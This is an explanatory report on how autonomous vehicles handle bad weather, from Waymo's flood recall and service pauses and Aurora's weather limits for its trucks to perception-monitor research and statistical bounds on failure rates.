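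### A flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, San Antonio's airport received 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. That day an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The water swept it into a creek. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier in April, and that nobody was hurt in either incident.

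The car on April 20 had detected the hazard, so the main failure was in the decision that followed. The filing doesn't explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. That decision is difficult partly because cameras and lidar can show where water covers a road but usually not how deep it is, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road would cause crashes.

Shallow water can move a car. A car 4.7 m long and 1.9 m wide displaces about 0.9 tonnes of water for every 10 cm the water rises above its underbody. If it weighs 2.2 tonnes and no water gets in, it floats when the water is about 25 cm above the underbody. The tyres lose grip before that, and a current pushes the car sideways. A detailed map could help estimate the depth of still water. If the water's edge is at a point where the mapped road is 60 cm higher than the bottom of the dip, the water at the bottom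 is about 60 cm deep.

Waymo changed its operating limits on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns them all, so it could apply the new limits to every car at once, whereas a recall of private cars has to reach their owners first.

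These limits were an interim remedy. They made a car less likely to encounter floodwater, but a car that did might still drive into it. Waymo was developing the final remedy when it filed the report in early May.

### Atlanta floods before the alert

The interim remedy failed within a month. On May 20, an empty Waymo in Atlanta drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo uses flash flood alerts from the National Weather Service to plan its operations, but the car reached the water before the agency issued one. The company needed either another way to detect the flood, such as rain measurements from its own cars, or software that would reliably stop the car at the water.

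Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. It had already stopped offering rides in San Antonio in late April, although its cars there had been driving without passengers. The pause later extended to Nashville, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. At its widest, the pause covered six of the 11 cities where Waymo offered paid rides.

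The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Waymo's service in Atlanta resumed on May 27, and that the company said it had restarted in the other cities too. Atlanta therefore lost about a week of service, or 2% of a year, and San Antonio lost about a month, or 8%.

### Three pauses in San Francisco

Waymo has paused its Bay Area service for rain at different points in the chain. The table shows three cases.

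| Date | Basis for the pause | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| December 25, 2025 | Official flash flood warning | After the warning |
| November 18, 2026 | Storm and flooded streets | After cars got stuck |
| November 23, 2026 | Forecast of heavy rain and very high tides | Before the storm |

Waymo had ended its Christmas service pause by the following day, according to *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025).

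On November 18, Waymo tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. By then one car was blocking a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. A smaller fleet leaves fewer cars to get stuck but does not lower the risk to each one. Floods were still causing trouble for Waymo's cars seven months after the recall, but this does not prove that the recalled defect persisted, because the recall concerned faster roads and these cars were on city streets.

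Five days later, Waymo stopped before the storm arrived. The pause began at 4 a.m., after the city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Waymo completed about 51,000 rides a day across California in September, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). If half of them were in the Bay Area, a full-day pause there would lose about 25,000 rides on an ordinary day, and fewer on a day when the mayor asks people to stay at home.

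### Aurora's trucks in the rain

When Aurora launched driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025, its trucks could drive only by day and in clear weather, according to its *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Aurora added night driving in July. That summer, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said that if rain arrived unexpectedly, a truck would pull off the road and wait for someone to collect it.

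In October 2025, Aurora opened a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso, where dust storms can cut visibility quickly. According to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), a truck slows down in such conditions, and it pulls over or leaves the highway if it detects that its perception has degraded significantly. The company also reported that its combined sensors have twice the range of cameras in dense dust. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, doubling the range would let the truck drive only about 41% faster, ignoring reaction time.

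Aurora's driverless trucks were cleared to drive in rain and heavy wind in January 2026, a couple of weeks later than planned, according to Trucking Dive. The next month, Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported that the trucks could also drive in fog, and that bad weather had constrained driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025.

That is far more than the share of hours in which it rains in Texas. Long routes are probably part of the reason. If a route had five stretches, each with unsuitable weather 10% of the time independently of the others, the whole route would be clear only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, and weather would hold up the truck the other 41%. Neighbouring stretches often have bad weather together, which lowers the 41%, while a cautious forecast raises it.

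"Constrained" may include delays as well as cancelled trips. Aurora reports that it delivered every load on time, so it presumably scheduled runs around the weather or used trucks with human operators. It does not appear to have published a comparable figure for the months since the trucks were allowed to drive in rain, which would show how much operating time the wider limits have added.

Aurora's operating limits still excluded winter weather. During a storm in Texas in early 2026, the company tested its trucks only with a safety operator on board. Management said in the *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that conditions kept everybody off the road for most of the storm. An operating limit causes little extra downtime when human drivers have to stop too.

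### Hazards outside the weather categories

An operating limit based on rainfall doesn't reliably keep cars out of floods, because water collects from a wide area. If 50 mm of rain falls on 10 square kilometres and half of it runs off, 250,000 cubic metres of water flow towards the lowest ground. The flood at a creek crossing can peak after the rain has stopped, when a car's rain sensor no longer detects any. High tides can flood a street without rain, and were one reason for Waymo's November 23 pause.

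Black ice poses a similar problem. Weather stations measure air temperature about 2 m above the ground, and on a clear night the road surface can be several degrees colder. A station may report dry weather and 2 °C while meltwater is freezing on a bridge. A car on that bridge would be within every limit on snowfall, rain and visibility. A limit on road temperature or measured friction would address the hazard more directly, but applying it requires sensors on the road or enough passing cars to detect slipping.

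Even a sensible limit can rely on rain measured in the wrong place or over the wrong period. A gauge at an airport may miss a shower a few kilometres away, and an hourly average can hide short bursts. Ten minutes at 60 mm/h followed by fifty minutes at 12 mm/h averages 20 mm/h, which just meets the limit in the earlier example. Kim and colleagues' lidar could no longer detect a steel sign 40 m away at only 30 mm/h, so a car could fail to detect objects during the burst even though the hourly average met the limit.

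Weather that changes during a trip is a bigger problem for trucks than for robotaxis. A truck takes nearly four hours to drive the 240 miles between Dallas and Houston at 65 mph, and a thunderstorm can form in less than an hour. The truck therefore has to keep checking whether it can still reach a safe stopping place. Suppose a dust storm is 20 miles ahead and approaching at 30 mph, and the next exit is 10 miles away. The truck reaches the exit in about 9 minutes and would meet the storm in about 13. It should take that exit unless it is certain to reach another one before the storm.

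### When stopping causes harm

How safe a stopped vehicle is depends on where it stops. It may cause a rear-end collision in the lane of a fast road, flood in a dip, or block an ambulance at a junction. Software that chooses a minimal risk condition has to compare these risks with the risk of driving on slowly.

Many cars stopping at once can create a further hazard. Fortune (2025) reported that a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, affected up to 130,000 customers, and that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) mainly attributes the gridlock to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. Its cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that a dark junction was safe to cross, and the sudden increase in requests delayed some answers.

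A storm can also affect a whole fleet at once, although weather was not the cause in that case. If 300 cars need help at the same moment, and 20 people each spend two minutes per car, the last car waits half an hour. An operator with enough staff for an average day may have far too few in a storm. Pausing service early and bringing cars back in small groups avoids such a queue.

A stopped truck must also warn other drivers. US rules require its driver to set out reflective triangles or similar warnings, which a driverless truck can't do. In October 2025 Aurora received federal approval to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Beacons are useful in clear air, but Arizona advises drivers who pull over in a dust storm to turn off all their lights, because drivers behind may follow the lights off the road. A driverless truck may need different warnings for different weather.

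### Safety standards and rules

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor. The San Antonio incident appears to fall under ISO 21448, because the car detected the water but responded inadequately.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazards, developers should improve the system or restrict its use, as Waymo did in its interim remedy. They should look for unknown hazards through testing and, after release, by monitoring vehicles on the road. Each company should set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the standard contains no general limit for rain or fog.

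ISO 34503, from 2023, gives companies a common way to describe an operational design domain. It covers scenery (such as road types), environmental conditions (such as rain and fog) and moving elements (such as traffic). A company could use it to allow driving in rain of up to 20 mm/h with visibility of at least 200 m, and to exclude flooded roads. Ice and standing water are properties of the road surface, so a company that fills in only the weather categories will leave them out.

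Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. UN Regulation No. 157, which is binding and has been in force since 2021, covers Level 3 lane keeping. It requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and respond, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. The broader UN rules of June 2026 also cover driverless vehicles. New UN regulations usually take effect more than six months after adoption, so these were probably not yet in force in early December.

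In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles rather than getting advance approval as in the UN system, and no federal vehicle standard appears to set a weather limit for automated driving. NHTSA mostly intervenes afterwards, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. A separate federal rule for commercial trucks, which gives no numerical limits, requires extreme caution when snow, ice, fog, rain or dust affects visibility or traction, and requires drivers to stop if conditions become sufficiently dangerous.

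California's rules go further for robotaxis. Since 2018 they have required companies applying for a deployment permit to identify conditions in which their vehicles can't operate reliably, and they list snow, fog, black ice and wet roads as examples. The state can also narrow a company's limits. In November 2026 it temporarily banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several incidents, according to ABC News. In one, three cars entered an active construction zone.

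### Lost rides and avoided crashes

The best limit depends partly on what passengers do when the service stops. The table uses invented numbers for a service with a million rides a year. It assumes that everyone who can't get a robotaxi drives instead.

| Weather | Rides a year | Serious crashes with robotaxis | Serious crashes if riders drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry or light rain | 950,000 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
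| Moderate rain | 40,000 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Heavy rain | 9,000 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Extreme rain | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With no limit, the robotaxis have 2.25 serious crashes a year. Pausing in heavy and extreme rain cancels 1% of rides and reduces the total, including crashes by people who drive instead, to 1.26. Also pausing in moderate rain cancels another 4% of rides and raises the total to 1.34, because in this example robotaxis are safer than human drivers in moderate rain. If many people stay at home when the service stops, the stricter limit looks better.

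The operator knows least about extreme rain, which has the fewest rides but the greatest effect on the result. If the robotaxis' true figure in extreme rain were 0.10 crashes a year instead of 1.00, pausing then would prevent no crashes. The operator must also act on forecasts. If only one in five forecasts of extreme rain is right and the operator pauses for all of them, it loses about 5,000 rides to avoid the risk on 1,000.

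Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that Waymo's pause in May was the responsible choice in the short term. In the long term, he said, a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. Better performance in heavy rain would let the operator in the example restore 9,000 rides a year. Trucking companies have a stronger incentive because their trucks earn money only while moving. A truck that could otherwise run 20 hours a day would lose an average of 8 of them if weather stopped it 40% of the time.

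## Software that tries to flag unfamiliar weather

Tesla's degradation detection is a runtime monitor, software that runs alongside the perception system and estimates whether the vehicle can rely on that system's output. The error rates of Tesla's software aren't public, so most evidence on how well runtime monitors work comes from research.

A monitor calculates a score for each frame (a camera image or lidar scan) and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The main types of monitor differ in what the score measures.

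| Score | Weather failures it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's own confidence | Unfamiliar input that leads to low-confidence boxes | Objects that get no box |
| Disagreement among several models | Unfamiliar input | Objects that all the models miss |
| Distance from the training data | Unfamiliar input, including a changed road scene that looks unusual | Information loss in weather that the training data covers |
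| Disagreement between sensors | Information loss in one sensor | Objects that every sensor misses |
| Visibility or lens blockage | Information loss | Unfamiliar input that leaves visibility unchanged |

None of these scores measures how slippery the road is, so a vehicle needs a separate estimate of friction.

### How the scores work

Developers can measure disagreement by training several networks, as in the earlier example of epistemic uncertainty, or by running one network several times with random parts switched off. But if a car ahead returns no lidar points, every network will probably predict an empty lane, so the disagreement score will stay low.

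Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, measured distance from the training data as follows:

1. Pass each training image through the first part of the network, which turns it into a grid of numerical features.
2. Average each feature over the whole image, which leaves one list of numbers per image.
3. Do the same for a new image.
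4. Calculate the distance from the new list to its 50th-nearest neighbour among the training images. A large distance means that the image is unusual.

A related method trains a network to compress normal data and then reconstruct it. The network reconstructs unusual data badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the score. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) applies this to sequences of lidar scans. Training requires no examples of failure. Another lidar method measures a scan's distance from a learned centre. In simulated tests, this distance had a rank correlation of up to 0.82 with rainfall, according to the survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022).

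Comparing sensors helps only when at least one of them has detected the object. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the nuScenes driving dataset. The camera detector missed 42.6% of cars and the lidar detector 28.3%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 12% of cars, but both missed 23%. Many of the objects missed by both were probably distant, since the share of all objects that both missed rose from 5% within 10 m to 58% beyond 50 m. The study did not separate the results by weather.

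When sensors disagree, the monitor has to work out which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and comparing each sensor's data with the prediction. If the camera data differs sharply from the prediction and the radar data doesn't, the camera is more likely to be wrong.

Direct measurements can be simpler. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides a camera image into tiles and estimates the fraction of each tile covered by dirt or water, so that the car can clean the lens when needed. *SoilingNet* (2019) notes that software can also reduce its confidence in the dirty region and keep using the rest of the image. For lidar, *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) measures how scattered the points are, which can reveal noise from either rain or a faulty sensor.

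For *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues recorded camera, lidar and radar data in controlled rain and fog. Their method detects degradation, estimates its severity and locates the affected data. But Dreissig and colleagues caution that most lidar methods of this kind come from weather chambers, which usually don't reproduce real conditions exactly.

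### Why confidence fails on a missed car

Suppose three cars are ahead in fog. The detector draws boxes around two of them, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.91, and outputs nothing for the third. The average confidence is 0.93, the same as if the third car were not there. The missed car can't trigger a low-confidence alarm, because the detector only assigns scores to the boxes it draws.

The same gap affects calibration, the usual test of whether confidence scores are trustworthy. Researchers group a detector's boxes by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its boxes that are right. The calibration error is the average difference, so it doesn't count objects the detector missed.

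In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset and tested them on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images. The table shows results for YOLOv8n, a small, fast detector.

| Conditions | Buses found | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 49% | 1.6 points |
| Rain | 29% | 1.4 points |
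| Snow | 29% | 1.5 points |
| Night | 9% | 1.4 points |

Calibration improved slightly while the detector missed many more buses. Weather is probably not the only reason for the misses, since BDD100K comes from the US and ACDC from Switzerland, where buses look different. The snow images also contain only 68 buses. Still, the results show that a detector's confidence can stay well calibrated while its recall drops sharply.

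A detector sometimes misses a car because it scores the car's box just below the threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested how many such objects a lower threshold recovers. They aimed to miss no more than 20% of objects in DAWN, a set of real images taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. A separate threshold for each kind of weather met the target, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image.

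Meeting the 20% target produced many more false boxes at night. On BDD100K, a threshold chosen for clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, and meeting the target produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. Evidence of a missed car may therefore exist but be hard to pick out among the false detections. The vehicle also has to identify the weather to choose the right threshold, and Taylor and colleagues' camera-based estimators failed to isolate fog.

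Segmentation networks assign a class and a confidence value to every pixel. Schmidt and colleagues found that averaging these values over an image did not help them recognise bad weather. They tested two networks trained on Cityscapes and measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad-weather image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On ACDC, the networks' average uncertainty scored 0.30 and 0.45, which means it tended to be lower in bad weather than in clear weather. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this partly to the averaging, which discards where in the image the uncertainty is, and partly to poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates.

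### Results on real driving data

A monitor that measured distance from the training data worked much better in the same experiment. With the threshold set to flag 95% of ACDC's images, it flagged only 0.2% to 0.3% of normal Cityscapes images. This result may overstate how well the monitor detects unfamiliar weather, because the two datasets also differ in camera and country.

Other monitors try to predict mistakes directly. An early example, *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), searches a traffic-sign detector's internal features for traces of signs the detector missed. It did better than two simpler methods in simulated fog and rain. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) trains a small network on features from several layers of an object detector to predict whether the detector has missed at least one object in a frame.

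They tested it on BDD100K, which includes varied weather, but did not report results for each kind. For a detector called DETR, the monitor caught 87% of frames with a missed object, compared with 58% for a monitor that used only confidence scores. For another detector, Faster R-CNN, it caught 97%, but its AUROC was only 0.72. Together, those two figures imply that it also raised alarms on at least 26% of frames with no missed object.

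Knowing the weather seems to help monitors surprisingly little in predicting whether a detector has missed an object. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, gave several monitors BDD100K's labels for weather, road type and time of day, along with measures of blur, brightness and contrast. The table's rates for these monitors follow from the published results, but they are approximate because those results imply different shares of bad frames for different monitors.

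| Monitor | What it tries to flag | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data (Schmidt and colleagues) | ACDC images among Cityscapes images | 95% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Internal features, DETR (Keser and Knoll) | Frames with a missed object | 87% | At least 7% |
| Internal features, Faster R-CNN (Keser and Knoll) | Frames with a missed object | 97% | At least 26% |
| Weather and image quality, decision tree (Salvi and colleagues) | Frames with a missed object | 47% | 35% |
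| Weather and image quality, fuzzy rules (Salvi and colleagues) | Frames with a missed object | 4% | 2% |
| Random guessing (Salvi and colleagues) | Frames with a missed object | 51% | 39% |

The decision tree did about as well as guessing. A likely reason is that a weather label describes the whole scene, while a miss depends on details such as how far away a particular car is and what partly hides it. Salvi and colleagues had also removed the conditions in which their detector was least reliable, which left less for the monitors to find.

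### New weather and wrong perception

The table mixes recognising unfamiliar weather with predicting when perception is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge monitors by how well they predict errors. In experiments on popular datasets, they found that excellent results at recognising new inputs can give a false impression of safety. Choosing a monitor by those results also failed to select the one that was best at catching errors.

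Schmidt and colleagues' fog test shows how far the two tasks overlap. They added simulated fog to Cityscapes images, so the camera and streets stayed the same. The table converts their fog levels to visibility and shows the segmentation score of one of their networks.

| Visibility | False alarms when the monitor catches 95% of foggy images | Segmentation score (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 84% | 75.8 |
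| 300 m | 45% | 73.6 |
| 150 m | 7% | 68.5 |

The monitor works best in the fog that most reduces segmentation accuracy, so novelty is a reasonable stand-in for error here. Schmidt and colleagues report correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between the monitor's results and segmentation accuracy. But each correlation comes from only three fog levels, too few for even 0.99 to be statistically significant.

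The relationship looks weaker when something other than fog changes. Schmidt and colleagues class A2D2, another driving dataset, as a minor shift from Cityscapes, yet the monitor separated the two with false alarms on less than 1% of normal images. By this measure, the monitor detected a change of camera and streets more easily than fog that cut the segmentation score by several points. A company that used this monitor in a new city could get constant alarms on sunny days.

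New weather can also be harmless. Mahin and colleagues' YOLOv8n had no training images of fog, yet its average precision was no lower in ACDC's fog than in clear weather, while it fell by 29% in rain, 24% in snow and 58% at night. Schmidt and colleagues' monitor flagged 95% of ACDC images. If the four conditions are equally common, it must have flagged at least 80% of the foggy ones. A vehicle that stopped at every alarm would therefore often have stopped for fog that did this detector little harm.

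The opposite mistake, failing to flag a scan that is missing a hazard, is more dangerous. If a developer adds thousands of scans from dense fog to the training data, a new foggy scan will be close to its neighbours and its distance score will stay low. The score will stay low even if fog has blocked every echo from a car 30 m ahead, so that the lidar can't detect it. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, too, weather stops being a "corner case" once the training data includes it. Familiarity shows that the developer has collected similar data, but it is little evidence that the data contains enough information to find the car.

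*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a method in which engineers first decide how large a perception error the vehicle's controller can tolerate, then build a monitor to predict when the error will exceed that limit. A position error of half a metre might be acceptable for a car 80 m away but not for a cyclist alongside, so a good monitor has to use information about the driving situation as well as the image.

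### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if bad frames are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad frames and misfires on 5% of good ones, and 1% of all frames are bad. In 100,000 frames:

- 1,000 frames are bad, and the monitor flags 950 of them.
- 99,000 frames are good, and the monitor flags 4,950 of them.

Only 950 of the 5,900 alarms, about 16%, are right. At ten frames per second, a false alarm would come about every two seconds on average. To make half the alarms right without catching fewer bad frames, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%.

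The result depends heavily on how common bad frames are.

| Share of frames that are bad | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

The same monitor is therefore much more useful in a storm than on an average day. A vehicle can combine the monitor with other evidence, such as a weather warning or rain on the windscreen, and require a higher score for an alarm when the sky is clear.

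If only 1% of frames were bad, at most 4% of the alarms from Keser and Knoll's monitor for Faster R-CNN would be correct. They count a frame as bad if the detector misses even one distant car. A monitor that looked only for misses in the vehicle's path would report fewer irrelevant errors, but the frames it was meant to catch would also be rarer.

### Combining frames over time

Weather usually lasts for minutes, so a monitor can check several frames before raising an alarm. Suppose it raises one only if it flags at least three of the last five frames. If its errors were independent from frame to frame, its false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.12%, and it would catch 99.9% of bad periods. With bad conditions 1% of the time, about 90% of alarms would be correct. At ten frames per second, the third bad frame arrives 0.2 s after the first, and a car at 30 m/s travels 6 m in that time.

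In practice the gain is smaller, because successive frames look almost the same. If reflections on a wet street cause a false alarm in one frame, they will probably cause one in the next. If all five frames always produced the same answer, the false-alarm rate would stay at 5%.

A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence over a flexible period. After each frame it updates a total:

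S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(p_bad / p_good))

Here p_bad is the probability of the current score in bad conditions, and p_good is its probability in good conditions. For the monitor in the example, a frame with an alarm adds log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and a frame without one subtracts the same amount. If the vehicle responds when the total passes 8, a response takes three alarms in a row, or a longer run in which frames with alarms outnumber frames without them by three.

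CUSUM detects changes faster when engineers know what the bad conditions look like. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested it on predictions of how other road users will move. Detection took 8.2 time steps on average when the new conditions were known in advance and 12.4 when they were unknown, while the false-alarm rate remained stable. If detecting bad weather also took 12.4 steps, the delay at ten steps per second would be 1.2 s, in which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 37 m. The driver in the earlier motorway example needed an alert at least 3.7 s before reaching a stopped vehicle, so the monitor would have to start detecting the change nearly 5 s before the car got there.

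*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over several time periods, because some changes are sudden and others gradual. Spray from a lorry can blind a camera within a second, while a film of road salt may take an hour to build up. A monitor that compares each frame only with the last few seconds could miss the salt. Averaging over a long period can hide brief failures, such as a detector missing a pedestrian for half a second.

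### Can a monitor learn from normal data alone?

Most distance-based monitors learn only from normal data, because nobody can collect examples of every unusual condition. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that this approach can't work in general.

In their setup, an algorithm trains on familiar data only. In use, a fraction α of inputs is unfamiliar, and the algorithm doesn't know α. For a decision rule h, the overall risk is

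R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

where R_in is the average loss on familiar inputs and R_out the average loss on unfamiliar ones. OOD detection is "learnable" if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest possible risk, given enough familiar data. It must do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

Fang and colleagues show that learnability requires the following condition for every α:

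min R_α = (1 − α) · min R_in + α · min R_out

The minimum on the left must use a single rule, while those on the right can use different rules. The condition can fail if familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Suppose half of the familiar images and half of the unfamiliar ones are the same kind of grey image, and the rest are easy to tell apart. Flagging nothing makes R_in zero, and flagging everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But any single rule must either flag the grey images or accept them, so if α is 50%, it gets at least a quarter of all images wrong. The better choice depends on α, which the training data contains no information about.

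Separating the two kinds of data is not enough either. Suppose no training image shows a pale, low-contrast street. Such images might be ordinary hazy mornings that the sample missed, or they might be dangerous fog. The training data could be identical in both cases, so the algorithm would make the same decision and be wrong in one of them. Fang and colleagues prove a version of this under three assumptions: the set of possible rules has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), for each input at least one rule can flag it, and rules can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. They also prove that detection becomes learnable under narrower conditions, such as suitable rules and a finite number of possible inputs. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for this to help in practice.

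*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that similar limits apply when researchers score monitors by AUROC, so choosing a better threshold does not avoid them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proved that detection may not be learnable even if familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap and the algorithm can use any rule. The paper also found that detection is learnable if the two kinds of data are at least some known distance apart, because the algorithm can then accept everything close to a training example and flag the rest.

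These theorems rule out a method that is guaranteed to work for every possible kind of unfamiliar data, but they do not show that a particular monitor will fail in a particular snowstorm. Fang and colleagues define unfamiliar data as objects from classes absent in training, whereas fog leaves the classes the same. Garov and Chaudhuri's result applies more directly to weather because it does not depend on classes, and they mention novel driving conditions as an example.

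### What weather physics adds

Fog multiplies contrast at distance d by t = exp(−σd), where σ is the extinction coefficient. A monitor can use this relationship to estimate visibility without having trained on any foggy images.

Suppose a stored clear-weather image shows a difference of 80 brightness steps between a dark door and a pale wall 60 m away, and the camera now records 20. Then t is 0.25, σ is ln(4)/60 or 0.023 per metre, and visibility is about 130 m. A second landmark, 30 m away, can show whether fog is the cause. This fog would leave 50% of the contrast there, whereas a smeared lens would reduce the contrast of both landmarks by roughly the same factor, because its effect doesn't depend on distance.

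Physics can also supply the known gap that Garov and Chaudhuri's positive result requires. If an operator treats visibility above 200 m as normal and wants an alarm below 100 m, an object 60 m away keeps at least 41% of its contrast in normal conditions and at most 17% in alarm conditions. Between 100 and 200 m, either answer is acceptable. The measurement still has to be accurate enough to distinguish 17% from 41%, which is harder in patchy fog.

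Lidar allows a similar estimate in snow. *On the Importance of Quantifying Visibility for Autonomous Vehicles under Extreme Precipitation* (2022) defines visibility using the probability that a laser pulse reaches an object without hitting a snowflake. Suppose 10% of pulses hit a flake within the first 5 m. If the snow is uniform, 10% of the remaining pulses hit one in each further 5 m, and only 5% of the original pulses travel about 142 m without hitting one.

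A visibility estimate in metres is more practical than a novelty score because the planner can compare it with the stopping distance. A novelty score measures the distance between feature lists, which doesn't translate into a safe speed. With 130 m of visibility, the 111 m stopping distance in the motorway example leaves little margin, but halving the speed leaves plenty.

However, each physical model covers only the effect it describes. The fog equation can't detect black ice or a stop sign plastered with snow. Engineers can add a measurement for each hazard they know about and use a novelty score as a backup for the others. Garov and Chaudhuri's guarantee does not apply to those others, because nobody knows their minimum distance from normal data.

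## What can be guaranteed about failure rates in a new climate

A company moving into a snowier climate would like an upper limit on its vehicles' failure rate before the first storm. Runtime monitors can't provide one, because nobody can guarantee that they will flag every unfamiliar condition. Statistical methods can provide a limit, but each assumes something about how the old and new conditions are related, and weather violates several of these assumptions.

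### Adding up the risk by weather type

Write f_w for the share of miles driven in weather type w, and r_w for the failure rate per mile in that weather. The overall failure rate is

R = Σ f_w · r_w

Suppose snow makes up 0.5% of miles in the company's present cities and is 20 times as risky as clear weather, which has a failure rate of r. Then

R = 0.995r + 0.005 × 20r = 1.095r

Snow raises the total by less than 10%. If the total rests on 100 crashes, chance alone typically moves it by about as much, so the company could easily overlook the problem. In a city where snow makes up 10% of miles, the same software has a failure rate of

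R = 0.9r + 0.1 × 20r = 2.9r

This is 2.6 times the rate in the present cities, although neither the software nor the danger of a snowy mile has changed.

A company can take the new frequencies from weather records, but it also needs r_w for every type of weather, and r_w has to be the same in both places. "Snow" includes both dry and wet snow, so if the old cities get mostly dry snow and the new city gets wet snow that blocks radar, the old r_w for snow is too low. Splitting snow into finer types helps, but leaves fewer miles to estimate each rate. For weather the fleet has never driven in, the formula needs an r_w that nobody has measured.

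### What zero failures can show

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles in snow without a failure, and each mile has the same probability p of one, independently of the others. The probability of such a record is

(1 − p)^n ≈ exp(−np)

The chance of a failure-free record is about 5% when np = ln(20), or about 3. If p were above 3/n, that chance would be less than 5%, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The medical paper *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley. It recommends the rule to surgeons, who may otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

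For example, if a system drove 50,000 miles in snow without a failure, the bound would be 3/50,000, or 60 failures per million miles. This is not an estimate for Waymo, which has reported tens of thousands of snowy miles but not how many failures occurred in them.

For comparison, NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) lists 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion miles, or 1.9 per million miles. Waymo explains that this is the wrong benchmark for a single fleet because a collision between two cars counts as one crash in the national total, even though both drivers were in it. The fairer figure is the number of vehicles in crashes, which the US National Safety Council (NSC) lists from NHTSA's data. The table shows those counts divided by NHTSA's mileage.

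| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Bound from 50,000 miles, compared with human rate | Failure-free miles needed to match human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 3.3 | 18 times | 0.9 million |
| Non-fatal injury crash | 0.93 | 64 times | 3.2 million |
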